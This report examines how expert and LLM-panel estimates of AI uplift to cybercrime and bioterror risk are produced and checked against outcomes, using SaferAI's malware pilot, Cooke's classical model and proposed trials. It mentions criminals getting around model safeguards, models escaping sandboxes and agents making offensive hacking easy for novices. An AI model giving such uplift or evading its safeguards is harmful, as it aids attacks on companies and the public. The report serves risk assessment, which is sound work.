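# Validating expert estimates of AI misuse risk against observed outcomes

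## How experts' probabilities of AI-assisted attacks are produced

Estimates of AI misuse risk are numbers for how much access to AI would help someone do deliberate harm, such as writing malware or starting an epidemic. AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers collect these numbers from specialists because there is very little to measure, then use them to calculate total risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a shortage of data on harms directly traceable to AI systems, which makes it hard to check a risk calculation against reality.

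An elicited estimate is a probability or quantity that experts give when questioned under a set procedure, rather than a measured one. Outcome validation compares such an estimate with an outcome that occurred later or that the experts could not see at the time. This matters because experts can agree closely on a number and still be wrong.

The running example is a small pilot study from March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues). In it, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malware with the help of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The lead authors work at SaferAI, which builds quantitative models of AI risk.

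### Delphi and IDEA

Expert elicitation means questioning experts in a structured way to obtain numbers. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes it as a tool for critical decisions that must be made when data are absent or uninformative. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which the American research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, as *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it, each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down a probability with reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and the outliers' reasoning. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

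Collecting estimates from experts is slow. A three-round study typically takes three to four months, and in one American assessment of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years. Lorenz and Fritz cite this burden as a reason for their proposal to fill the panel with LLMs instead, which SaferAI has also tried.

The pilot used a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. Experts first investigate the question and give a private estimate. They then see how their answer compares with the others', discuss the differences with a facilitator, and give a second private estimate. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically, usually by averaging. The main difference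 from Delphi is that the experts don't have to reach a consensus. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and bring out evidence that only some of the group know about.

In the full protocol, experts must give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Earlier research had found that people are less overconfident when they choose that confidence level themselves.

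Hemming and colleagues tested the procedure on events that had not yet happened. In March 2016 they asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute survey tow at one reef later that year. One participant's best guess was 60, but he or she noticed the mistake during the discussion and changed it to 0.6. The actual count was 0.14. Across the 14 questions, a group's average was almost always more accurate than its individual members, and the second round improved on the first. The researchers could establish this because nearly all of the outcomes were known within about six months. The question on turtle strandings never got a usable answer because the data collection method changed midway. So there is good evidence that the procedure improves estimates of things like starfish counts and water temperature.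 It is harder to know whether it does the same for AI-assisted crime, because the outcomes there are mostly not yet known.

### What goes into a risk model

A probability that malware works is one ingredient of a risk, and a small one. A risk model splits a harmful scenario into steps, attaches an estimate to each, and combines them. For deliberate attacks, Murray, Barrett and colleagues use four factors:

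expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success breaks down further into steps. An intruder has to get in, run the malicious program and then reach the target, and failure at any step ends the attack. Each step therefore gets a conditional estimate, which assumes that the previous steps worked. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability that the whole chain succeeds.

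As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts per year, and the three steps succeed with probabilities of 20%, 25% and 40%. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.02, so 1,000 attempts yield an average of 20 successful attacks. At $5 million in damage per attack, the expected damage is $100 million per year. If the probability for the middle step were 35% instead of 25%, the overall probability would rise to 2.8%, the number of successful attacks to 28 and the damage to $140 million. At 65%, the damage would be $260 million. An error in one step's probability changes the expected damage by the same proportion, and errors in several steps multiply.

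If attacks succeeded more often, more criminals would presumably attempt them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not capture this effect.

The baseline is the starting value in such a calculation, with no AI assistance. The uplift is the change caused by access to AI, and it can appear in any of the factors. AI might make each attempt more likely to succeed, let one group make more attempts, or draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. In the invented example, the uplift at the middle step is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.4. Writers may report uplift either way, so it helps to check which one they mean.

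Estimates of added risk also depend on the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that AI companies increasingly report marginal risk, the increase over a comparison case, and that a few have begun comparing their models with competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use. A new model that looks dangerous against the pre-AI baseline can look almost harmless against the post-AI one. In SaferAI's work, and from here on, "baseline" means no AI assistance.

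Experts outside cybersecurity also give a baseline estimate followed by a conditional one. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual probability of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs gained certain abilities.

### The scenario and the question in the pilot

In the pilot's scenario, a cybercrime group attacks a large American company in the S&P 500. The group sends targeted deceptive emails (spear phishing), gets into the company's systems and installs malware. It then spreads through the network, gains administrator rights, and steals data or money or collects a ransom. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues divide this scenario into six components: how many groups would try, how often each would try, the probability of success at each of three steps, and the damage.

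The experts estimated only one of the six, the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware. The researchers chose this step because it depends heavily on coding, for which tests of AI ability already existed. They told the experts to assume that the phishing had worked and that the criminals had full use of the model, either by getting around its safeguards or by holding their own copy. The experts in the pilot did not estimate how likely criminals are to obtain such access.

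Murray and colleagues described the model's capability using Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from capture-the-flag contests, in which teams of security specialists break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a hidden piece of text. The fastest human team's time on each exercise gives a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers picked five exercises that resemble an attacker's work, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed in creating malware with the model's help if that exercise were the hardest one it could solve. They told the experts to assume that the criminals succeed 25% of the time without an LLM.

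Cybench is thus a measurable proxy for the quantity of interest. Nobody in the study observed a criminal writing malware, so the experts had to use their own judgment to infer a criminal's success from a solved exercise.

The experts made their estimates in a two-hour online workshop, which left little time for each one. For each exercise they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a first estimate with a short reason, five minutes to read one another's answers and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to enter a second estimate. The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and put people from the same organisation in different groups.

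Of the twenty people invited, eleven accepted. Two of those could not attend and two more left after an hour, so seven answered everything. Murray and colleagues then excluded the answers of two experts who had misread the question, as conversations after the workshop confirmed. In the published table of raw estimates, five people have an answer for every exercise.

### What the experts answered

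These are the second-round answers of those five, in per cent, against the baseline of 25.

| Exercise | What it involves | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Finding hidden parts of a malicious script | 7 min | 28, 28, 28 | 25.5, 25.5 |
| Network Tools | Exploiting a memory error in a small program | 42 min | 45, 35, 45 | 27, 28 |
| Unbreakable | Getting past a filter on typed commands | 123 min | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 |
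| Just Another Pickle Jail | Escaping a restricted Python environment | 244 min | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 |
| Frog WAF | Getting past a web firewall to run commands | 330 min | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 |

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve through the averages and marked on it the hardest exercises that models could reliably solve at the time. Those models (OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet) solved most exercises that take a human up to about half an hour, but few longer ones. Later models have solved much longer exercises. For the three earlier models, the estimated probability was 30–35%, an uplift of five to ten percentage points. For a model that could solve the whole benchmark, it was 40–65%.

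Both headline figures are a step removed from what the experts wrote down. They never gave a probability for o1 or any other named model, only for imaginary ones defined by an exercise, so the 30–35% depends on the curve between the first and second rows. And the upper figure hides something odd. For the hardest exercise shown, the average of the five answers is about 58%, comfortably inside the range of 40–65%, yet not one of the five answers is. Three people are above it and two are below. (Four exercises in Cybench took human teams longer still, so even Frog WAF is not quite the whole benchmark.)

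In the table, one member of Group A lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% between the second exercise and the third, explaining that the skill in the second looked more useful for malware. The expert seems to have made a sensible comparison of the exercises instead of rating the model. Under the condition in the question, a model whose limit is the third exercise should generally be able to do the second as well. Other participants reported feeling inclined to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

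### Why the two groups diverged

Both groups had the same material and procedure, and their first estimates were close. By the last exercise, their estimates were more than 30 points apart. Murray and colleagues attribute the gap to the argument each group settled on during discussion.

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical ability, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would supply what they lack. It also thought the harder contest exercises came close to the complications of real malware. Group B saw the exercises as isolated puzzles and thought that making malware that works inside a real company means dealing with many connected problems at once, so a model could excel at the exercises but add little to that work. It added that few people know how to use an LLM effectively for such work.

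The two sides disagree about how good a proxy Cybench is. They could accept every Cybench score and still differ by 30 percentage points on the probability of the crime. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two of the workshop's named participants, had already argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a risk assessment also has to cover how attackers adopt the technology and how much damage could follow. The published estimates are anonymous, so nobody can match that view to a row in the table.

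The pilot's five answers should carry less weight than five independent ones, because the raw estimates show people moving towards their own group. The answers are closer to two arguments, each with a number attached. On the fourth exercise, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after talking to colleagues who had written 55% and 60%. In Group B, one expert noted after the discussion that he or she should think more about "is this challenge representative of a real network environment" and less about difficulty. That may well have been an improvement in reasoning. But the two groups could not hear each other, and the averages might have been different if the organisers had divided the same people differently.

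Murray and colleagues also think that more contest exercises would not resolve the experts' disagreement, because it is not about the exercises. They recommend measuring the steps of the scenario more directly, for example by observing what people achieve with and without an LLM.

### The 25% was an estimate too

The 25% baseline is itself an elicited estimate. Professional forecasters produced it in a separate study, and the pilot gave it to the experts as their starting point. No one had counted how many groups tried to write this kind of malware without AI, or how many of them succeeded.

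This matters for everything in the table. Group B's answers never moved more than 13 points from the number it was given, so they would presumably all have been lower if the forecasters had said 10%. An estimate of uplift can also be roughly right when the baseline is badly wrong.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's larger follow-up, presents nine models of cyberattacks. Unlike the earlier study, it drew its baselines from historical data, including press reports and material from government agencies, police, security vendors and consultancies, and an expert reviewed each model. These baselines are tied more closely to real events, though people still had to generalise from case studies and patchy statistics to whole classes of attacker. The uplift from AI was still a matter of judgement. Nine specialists,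 out of 43 approached, gave estimates for one of the nine models, a ransomware attack on a small company. One expert's estimate with AI assistance was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. The researchers compared each expert's distance from the group with the uncertainty that expert reported, but cautioned that this comparison is limited because "all experts might be far from the true value". They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

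One participant in the pilot briefly checked their judgement against real-world outcomes, working from memory in a few minutes. This expert observed that existing models could probably already solve the easiest exercise, and that if this gave criminals substantial help, "I would expect to perhaps see some effects in the real world". The expert's estimate was 27% in the first round and 28% in the second, barely above the baseline. The inference depends on the unstated assumption that extra success by criminals would have become visible by then and that someone would have recognised AI as the cause.

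Checking experts' estimates against outcomes properly is difficult. Lorenz and Fritz point out that a single attack, whether it succeeds or fails, is compatible with a wide range of underlying probabilities, so no one event can confirm or refute a figure like 25%. Larger bodies of evidence can help test such a figure. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to do the same task with or without AI and compare how many succeed. Investigators of real attack campaigns can establish whether attackers used AI, for which steps, and how far they got. Researchers can also keep a dated record of many forecasts by the same people and score it as the outcomes arrive, to see whether events given a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

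## Checks that need no real-world outcome, and what they leave open

Trials, attack records and scored forecasts take time to collect, so researchers usually check an elicited estimate in faster ways first. They compare one panel with another, change the evidence to see whether the estimate changes, ask the panel to estimate quantities the researchers can look up, or add questions with known answers from the experts' field. Lorenz and Fritz treat accuracy on known quantities and response to evidence as necessary conditions, so failing either one disqualifies an estimator. An estimator that passes both can still be wrong about the quantity that matters, because neither check measures it.

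### Agreement between panels

If two panels give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is off by at least half the gap between them. On the hardest exercise in the malware pilot, Group A's answers averaged about 72% and Group B's 38%, so at least one group missed the true probability by about 17 points or more. Lorenz and Fritz calculate an average gap of 16.6 points across the five exercises, so at least one group was off by 8.3 points or more on average.

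Agreement offers no such guarantee, since two panels can share a mistake. Lorenz and Fritz put the pilot's questions to panels of five personas, all played by the same LLM. In the first version of their paper, the GPT-5.1 panel's answers were on average 5.0 points from Group A's. They point out that this is closer than the two human groups were to each other, but the same figures imply that the panel was at least 11.6 points from Group B. The panel was close to one of two groups that disagreed, and there is no outcome to show which group was right.

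The five personas can hardly be counted as five separate opinions, either. When the researchers replaced all five, including the malware analyst and the compliance officer, with identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates changed by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Claude Opus 4.1.

An expert whose answer is far from everyone else's should presumably be less sure of it. Murray and colleagues checked this in SaferAI's ransomware study by calculating, for each expert, the correlation between distance from the group and the width of the expert's plausible range. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert at the low end was about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it.

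### A disagreement that came from the wording

Panels can also disagree because they have answered different questions. The latest version of *Scalable Delphi* includes an example from a rerun of SaferAI's ransomware questions with LLM panels. One question was about the average ransom in a successful attack. The background sheet listed a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. SaferAI wanted the average among those who pay, but the wording also allowed an average over all successful attacks, counting non-payers as zero, which gives 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

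The human panel used the $550,000 reading throughout. In each of the two LLM panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz then clarified the question and ran the LLM panels again. The table gives the median first-round answers, in thousands of dollars, for an AI model that can solve only the easiest of five benchmark tasks and for one that can solve the hardest.

| Panel | Wording | Easiest task | Hardest task | Ratio |
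|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Original | 550 | 750 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | Original | 180 | 220 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | Clarified | 575 | 700 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Original | 175 | 575 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Clarified | 575 | 1,000 | 1.7 |

The GPT-5.1 panel estimated the same proportional increase under both wordings. Its threefold disagreement with the human experts came almost entirely from the starting figure. With the clearer wording, the Opus 4.1 panel's answer for the hardest task went from $175,000 below the human median to $250,000 above it. The Opus 4.1 panel and the human experts did disagree about the effect of AI, and the misreading had hidden the direction of their disagreement.

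The feedback round spread this mistake instead of catching it. Only one Opus 4.1 persona had started from $550,000. It cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000 after a summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, so the panel moved closer to agreement on the wrong quantity. A reader of the panel's written reasons would not have noticed the mistake, because the $165,000 calculation appeared only in the model's intermediate reasoning.

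Other gaps have no such explanation. The panels estimated how many criminal groups would attempt the attack if AI could solve the hardest task, against a baseline of 10. The median was 30 for the human panel, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. Both LLM panels cited the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a crowded market, yet their medians differed by more than a factor of six. Lorenz and Fritz also sorted 1,862 written reasons from human and LLM panels into eleven patterns. After accounting for the panel and the question, they found that the patterns explained less than 2% of the variation in estimated uplift. Sensible reasons are therefore poor evidence that an estimate is sound.

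### Response to evidence

An estimate that stays the same whatever the evidence is probably not based on the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz tested for this by asking LLM panels to predict how often various AI agents (models set up to work through tasks by themselves) succeed on a benchmark. They gave the panels the other agents' scores, sometimes with names and descriptions and sometimes without. In the first version of the paper, the correlation between predicted and actual scores on Cybench rose from around zero or below to more than 0.85 once the panels had full descriptions. On BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them, the correlation was already about 0.82 without names, because the panels could infer most of the pattern from the remaining scores.

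A panel can respond to evidence and still change its estimates by the wrong amount. In a separate exercise, Lorenz and Fritz reran an earlier expert study of melting ice sheets and added measurements made after 2018 to the briefing. The GPT-5.1 panel's median estimates fell by about 20%. For the year 2300 under high temperatures, the estimated contribution to sea level fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. The researchers do not claim that 20% was the right adjustment, and the estimate for 2300 cannot be compared with the actual outcome until then.

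SaferAI's study included a simpler test of consistency. A model that can solve a harder task as well as all the easier ones should not be less useful to a criminal. Yet the LLM estimators sometimes gave a lower uplift for the harder task, which clearly fails the test. The human experts' estimates of total risk rose steadily with difficulty. Murray and colleagues suspect that this may be partly because the experts saw all the tasks at once on the form. For one step of the attack, one expert gave the same answer for every task, which could reflect inattention or a considered view that the benchmark has no bearing on that step.

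### Accuracy on proxies

Benchmark scores have the advantage that anyone can look them up. BountyBench reports ten agents' success rates at detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities, which gives thirty figures. Lorenz and Fritz hid one figure at a time and asked an LLM panel to estimate it from the rest. They did much the same with Cybench and CyberGym. In the latest version of their paper, the correlations between predicted and true success rates were 0.91–0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the average error on Cybench was under five points for both. When the researchers asked for the Cybench scores with no context, the errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, so memorised results cannot explain most of the accuracy.

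These are good results, although a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. An estimator that is ten points too high every time still has a correlation of 1. Parts of the pattern are also easy to guess. One agent on BountyBench patched 87.5% of the vulnerabilities and detected 5%, and the other agents also did much worse at detection than at patching. According to the first version of the paper, guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79.

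The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausibility ranges contained the true value in only 39–80% of cases. If a risk model used four such estimates and the misses were independent, all four ranges would contain the true value about 41% of the time at the 80% rate and about 2% of the time at the 39% rate.

Some of the passes may also reflect a lack of data. Each CyberGym score rests on 1,507 tasks, which was enough for Lorenz and Fritz to detect small mismatches of 2.1–4.5 points between predicted and observed rates. Chance would rarely produce a mismatch of more than 0.6 points in a sample that large. The other two benchmarks have 40 tasks each, so chance alone could produce a mismatch of around four points, and a real error of that size would go unnoticed.

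A panel that can't predict benchmark scores probably shouldn't estimate how much AI helps criminals. But predicting the scores well is only evidence that the panel can judge how software performs on tests, since the data include no criminals or defenders. Lorenz and Fritz call the remaining gap between benchmarks and real outcomes "structural".

### Seed questions and Cooke's classical model

Seed questions bring the test closer to the experts' own work. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for using them, the classical model, in the late 1980s. Analysts ask each expert target questions, which the study is meant to answer, and seed questions from the same field. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi,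 2020) gives an example from an American study of food-borne illness, in which analysts asked experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200.

For each question, the expert gives three values. The true answer should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions.

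The calibration score measures how well the actual shares match the expected ones. It is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would show at least as large a mismatch by bad luck. For N seed questions:

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here pᵢ is the expected share in each bin, sᵢ is the observed share, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and one true answer falls below the expert's lowest value, one above the highest, and four in each of the two middle bins. The expert scores 0.83. An overconfident colleague with three true answers below, three above and four in the middle bins scores 0.002.

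An expert could earn a high calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution is compared with a neutral background, usually one that spreads probability evenly over the plausible answers.

Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight, and the analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel its best score. The panel's answer to a target question is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. Calibration tends to affect the weights more than information does. In the invented example, the overconfident colleague would need an information score more than 400 times higher than the other expert's to get the same weight.

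Averaging whole distributions, as the model does, can produce a very different result from averaging best guesses. On the salmonella question, the average of the 48 experts' middle values was 533, while the middle values of the combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights.

Weights based on the seed questions will look good on those same questions, so a fair test needs questions that were not used to set them. Target questions rarely get an answer, so Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, split the seed questions instead. They set the weights on 80% of them and scored the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. If neither method were better, a result that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand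 times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weighting did better in 42.

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable. Clemen removed one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies in 2008 and no significant difference across 40 a year later. Colson and Cooke argue that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights, because it shifts influence towards experts who did badly on the removed question. The argument is reasonable, but Cooke is an author of both favourable studies.

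In the 49 studies, performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones on the combined score because their ranges were narrower. Their calibration score on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights; a perfectly calibrated panel would average 0.5. A risk modeller who worries mainly about overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The evidence about individual experts is clearer. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and the differences between experts don't look like luck. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

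Seed questions can therefore show that an expert is bad at judging uncertainty in their own field, as many are. It is less certain that a good score carries over to the target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that it may not if the differences between experts' scores arose from circumstances specific to the seed questions.

This is a large gap for AI misuse. An analyst could ask what share of ransomware victims a named source will report as having paid next quarter, but that tests knowledge of the baseline. A specialist could know a lot about ransomware payments without knowing how much an LLM helps attackers. A seed question about uplift requires a measured uplift, which in practice means a trial.

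### Nine risk models, one with human estimates

SaferAI's nine cyber risk models depend heavily on these substitute checks. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Only the small-company ransomware scenario has human estimates of uplift. It has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of AI capability, so a complete set is 50 estimates per person. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five different specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

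The main evidence for trusting the eight sets of LLM estimates comes from the one scenario that both the human and LLM panels answered. In that scenario, the LLM probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the LLM estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, and the human panel's estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues accept that the LLM estimates of total risk may be systematically too low.

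In two of the scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of the time appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations and think both contributed. The LLM estimators reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also replaced the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. Only the first would be a finding about crime, since the second is a side effect of the method. Without an observed outcome to compare against, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction each accounts for.

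Murray and colleagues would prefer to measure uplift in trials, but they give three reasons for relying on experts instead. Trials are costly. Some are infeasible, such as a realistic trial in which elite state hackers attack espionage targets. And trials can only measure existing AI systems, while the risk models also have to cover more capable systems that don't exist yet.

The first two reasons are convincing for espionage but much less so for phishing, which needs neither elite attackers nor secret targets. The third is a good reason to make forecasts as well as run trials. Trials could still test the part of the forecast that covers existing systems, and if the experts were badly wrong there, their estimates for future systems would deserve less trust.

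### Do these probabilities have an observable truth?

Beyond the practical difficulties, there is a more basic disagreement about what the estimates describe. Lorenz and Fritz distinguish them from ordinary forecasts. A forecast concerns an event that either happens by some date or doesn't, so anyone can score it afterward. The chance that a particular attacker succeeds against a particular target is a hidden property of the present situation, and later events rarely settle it. In their view, checking such an estimate against the truth is "impossible by construction".

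The gaps in the data support them. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they detect, and they often keep quiet to protect their reputation. Calculating a success rate also requires a count of failures, which nobody has for most kinds of attack. Even a well-measured rate may be out of date, because quantities such as ransom payments can fluctuate wildly from year to year. Many of the estimates also concern hypothetical AI models, and nobody can observe attacks that use those.

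The opposing view is that a series of outcomes can test a probability, even though no single attack can reveal it. Suppose 20 teams of volunteers with limited skills tried to build working malware on a test network, with help from a model that could solve the pilot's hardest exercise. Group A's average answer implies about 14 successes, and Group B's average of 38% implies seven or eight. If Group B were right and the teams worked independently, 14 or more successes would occur less than 1% of the time. The trial wouldn't reveal the true probability for a criminal group, because the volunteers wouldn't be criminals and the network wouldn't be a real company's, but Group B would still need to explain a result that high.

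Lorenz and Fritz are closer to this position than their strongest statements suggest. In the first version of their paper, they suggested narrowing the gap with "red-team exercises with controlled outcomes", in which testers play the attacker under known conditions, and with longitudinal studies that compare estimates with later incidents. They warned that both present practical and ethical challenges. The word "impossible" therefore seems too strong. Evidence could favour one of two estimates that are 34 points apart even if it can't establish the exact probability.

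It does require a question about something countable. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to treat each target question as a thought experiment, a measurement that is feasible in principle but not in practice. They add that describing the impractical experiment often brings to mind a practical one that someone has already done.

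## Wording an estimate so that an outcome can contradict it

According to the malware pilot, the AI models of early 2025 raised a criminal group's chance of successful malware development from 25% to 30–35%. Hardly any result could contradict this estimate as it stands, even though it sounds precise. A supporter could explain away a success rate of 60% in a trial by saying that the test network was too poorly defended, or a rate of 10% by saying that the participants had too little time. To prevent this, the people making an estimate have to write down beforehand what they will count and which results would show that they were wrong.

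Experts in the pilot workshop noticed some of the gaps in the question and asked what level of defence to assume, how good the average criminal group is at using LLMs, and how long the group has. Murray and colleagues add that the question didn't specify whether the model solves an exercise once or consistently, and in one attempt or several. They saw experts make slightly different assumptions, so the published averages combine answers to somewhat different questions.

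### What to settle in advance

| Item | What the pilot specified |
|---|---|
| Actor | A cybercrime group, skills left open |
| Target | A company in the S&P 500, after successful phishing |
| Defences | Nothing |
| AI system | An imaginary model, defined by the hardest exercise it can solve |
| Safeguards | None in the way, since the group has full use of the model |
| Number of tries and time allowed | Nothing |
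| What counts as success | "Creating malware" |
| Denominator | Nothing |
| Rate or single event | A probability for one group |
| Evidence and judge | Nothing |
| Results that would contradict the estimate | Nothing |
| Date | Published in March 2025, with the raw answers |

The most basic gap is in the definition of success. The experts answered a question about creating malware, but the step in the risk model is developing and deploying it. If a group writes a working program and the company's security software deletes it within a minute, the group has created malware but arguably failed to deploy it.

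The level of defence is therefore the first of the experts' questions to settle, and their written reasons show how much their estimates depended on it. One expert thought that malware made with the weakest model would probably be easy to detect. Another expected a stronger model to help find vulnerabilities but not to help evade the monitoring software that companies install. If the target company has no monitoring, neither objection applies and the estimates should presumably rise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, contains a similar contrast. The model could attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish without human help, but those test networks lacked defensive tools. In a harder test, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer environment).

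The estimate needs a deadline because AI may make attackers faster without making them more skilled. One expert said roughly this about the easiest exercise. If that is right, groups with and without AI might do equally well given six months but very differently given a week. The 25% baseline also lacks a deadline and needs the same one.

The number of attempts can change a figure even more. If a group has a 30% chance on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The baseline rises too, from 25% to 58%. Real attempts by one group are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but experts still have to state whether their estimate is for one attempt or several. The UK's AI Security Institute sets a good example by reporting its recent results on hacking exercises as averages of five runs, each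 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

A related choice is the denominator, the total against which successes are counted. Suppose ten groups make ten attempts each, and three of the groups succeed once each. The success rate is 30% per group and 3% per attempt. An analyst who compares a per-group estimate of 30% with the per-attempt rate will wrongly conclude that the estimate was ten times too high.

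An estimate for "current models" also goes out of date quickly, so it has to name the AI system. In an earlier RAND study, participants with 2025 models almost never solved the harder exercises. For RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a programming agent, running two later models. It solved each one in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20.

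Naming the model in an estimate may not be enough, because safeguards can change what a model does. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes filters that detect cyber requests to Fable 5 and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

Whether to estimate a rate or a single event depends on how common the outcome is. In the invented example from the start of this report, 1,000 attempts produce 20 successful attacks at a success rate of 2%, and 28 at 2.8%. Asking whether at least one attack will succeed wouldn't help distinguish these rates, because the answer is almost certainly yes at both. A single-event question is more useful for a rare outcome, such as a large epidemic, that will nearly always occur once or not at all in a year.

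Finally, someone has to judge the evidence, and the estimate has to be fixed before that person sees any of it. Publishing the exact wording, the numbers and the rules for excluding answers, with a date, can be enough. Murray and colleagues dropped two experts who had misread the question, which was reasonable because no outcome existed. If they had done so after a trial, readers could not have known whether they were correcting an error or making the estimate fit the result.

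### The pilot's estimate, rewritten

Here is one way to turn the 30–35% into a testable claim, using 32% as a single figure:

> Of 100 teams of three IT workers who have never written malware, 32 will get a program of their own running on a copy of a large company's network and keep it there for 24 hours, undetected by the monitoring software or the staff on duty. Each team starts with one employee's login, has ten working days and one try at deployment, and uses OpenAI's o1 without safeguards. Of another 100 teams, assigned at random to work without AI, 25 will succeed. Two security engineers who do not know which teams had AI will judge success from the network's logs. Fewer than 23 or more than 41 successes with AI will count against the estimate. The organisers publish this text before the first team starts.

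Apart from the 25% and the approximate 32%, the details are invented. The original experts answered a vaguer question, and some of them might answer this one with 10% or 60%. The organisers would have to ask them again before holding them to the new version.

The limits of 23 and 41 allow for luck. If each team had a 32% chance of success, the number of successes would fall outside these limits only about 4% of the time. A trial of this size could therefore expose a badly wrong estimate. But the baseline of 25 is also within the limits, so the trial could not reliably distinguish the pilot's small uplift from no uplift.

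Careful wording can't make all of the original claim testable. The success rate for "a cybercrime group" in general has no known denominator, and a trial with IT workers can't supply one. The test would also have to use o1 or one of the other two models that the 30–35% refers to, because a result with a 2026 model would be evidence about a different estimate.

### When a conditional estimate can be scored

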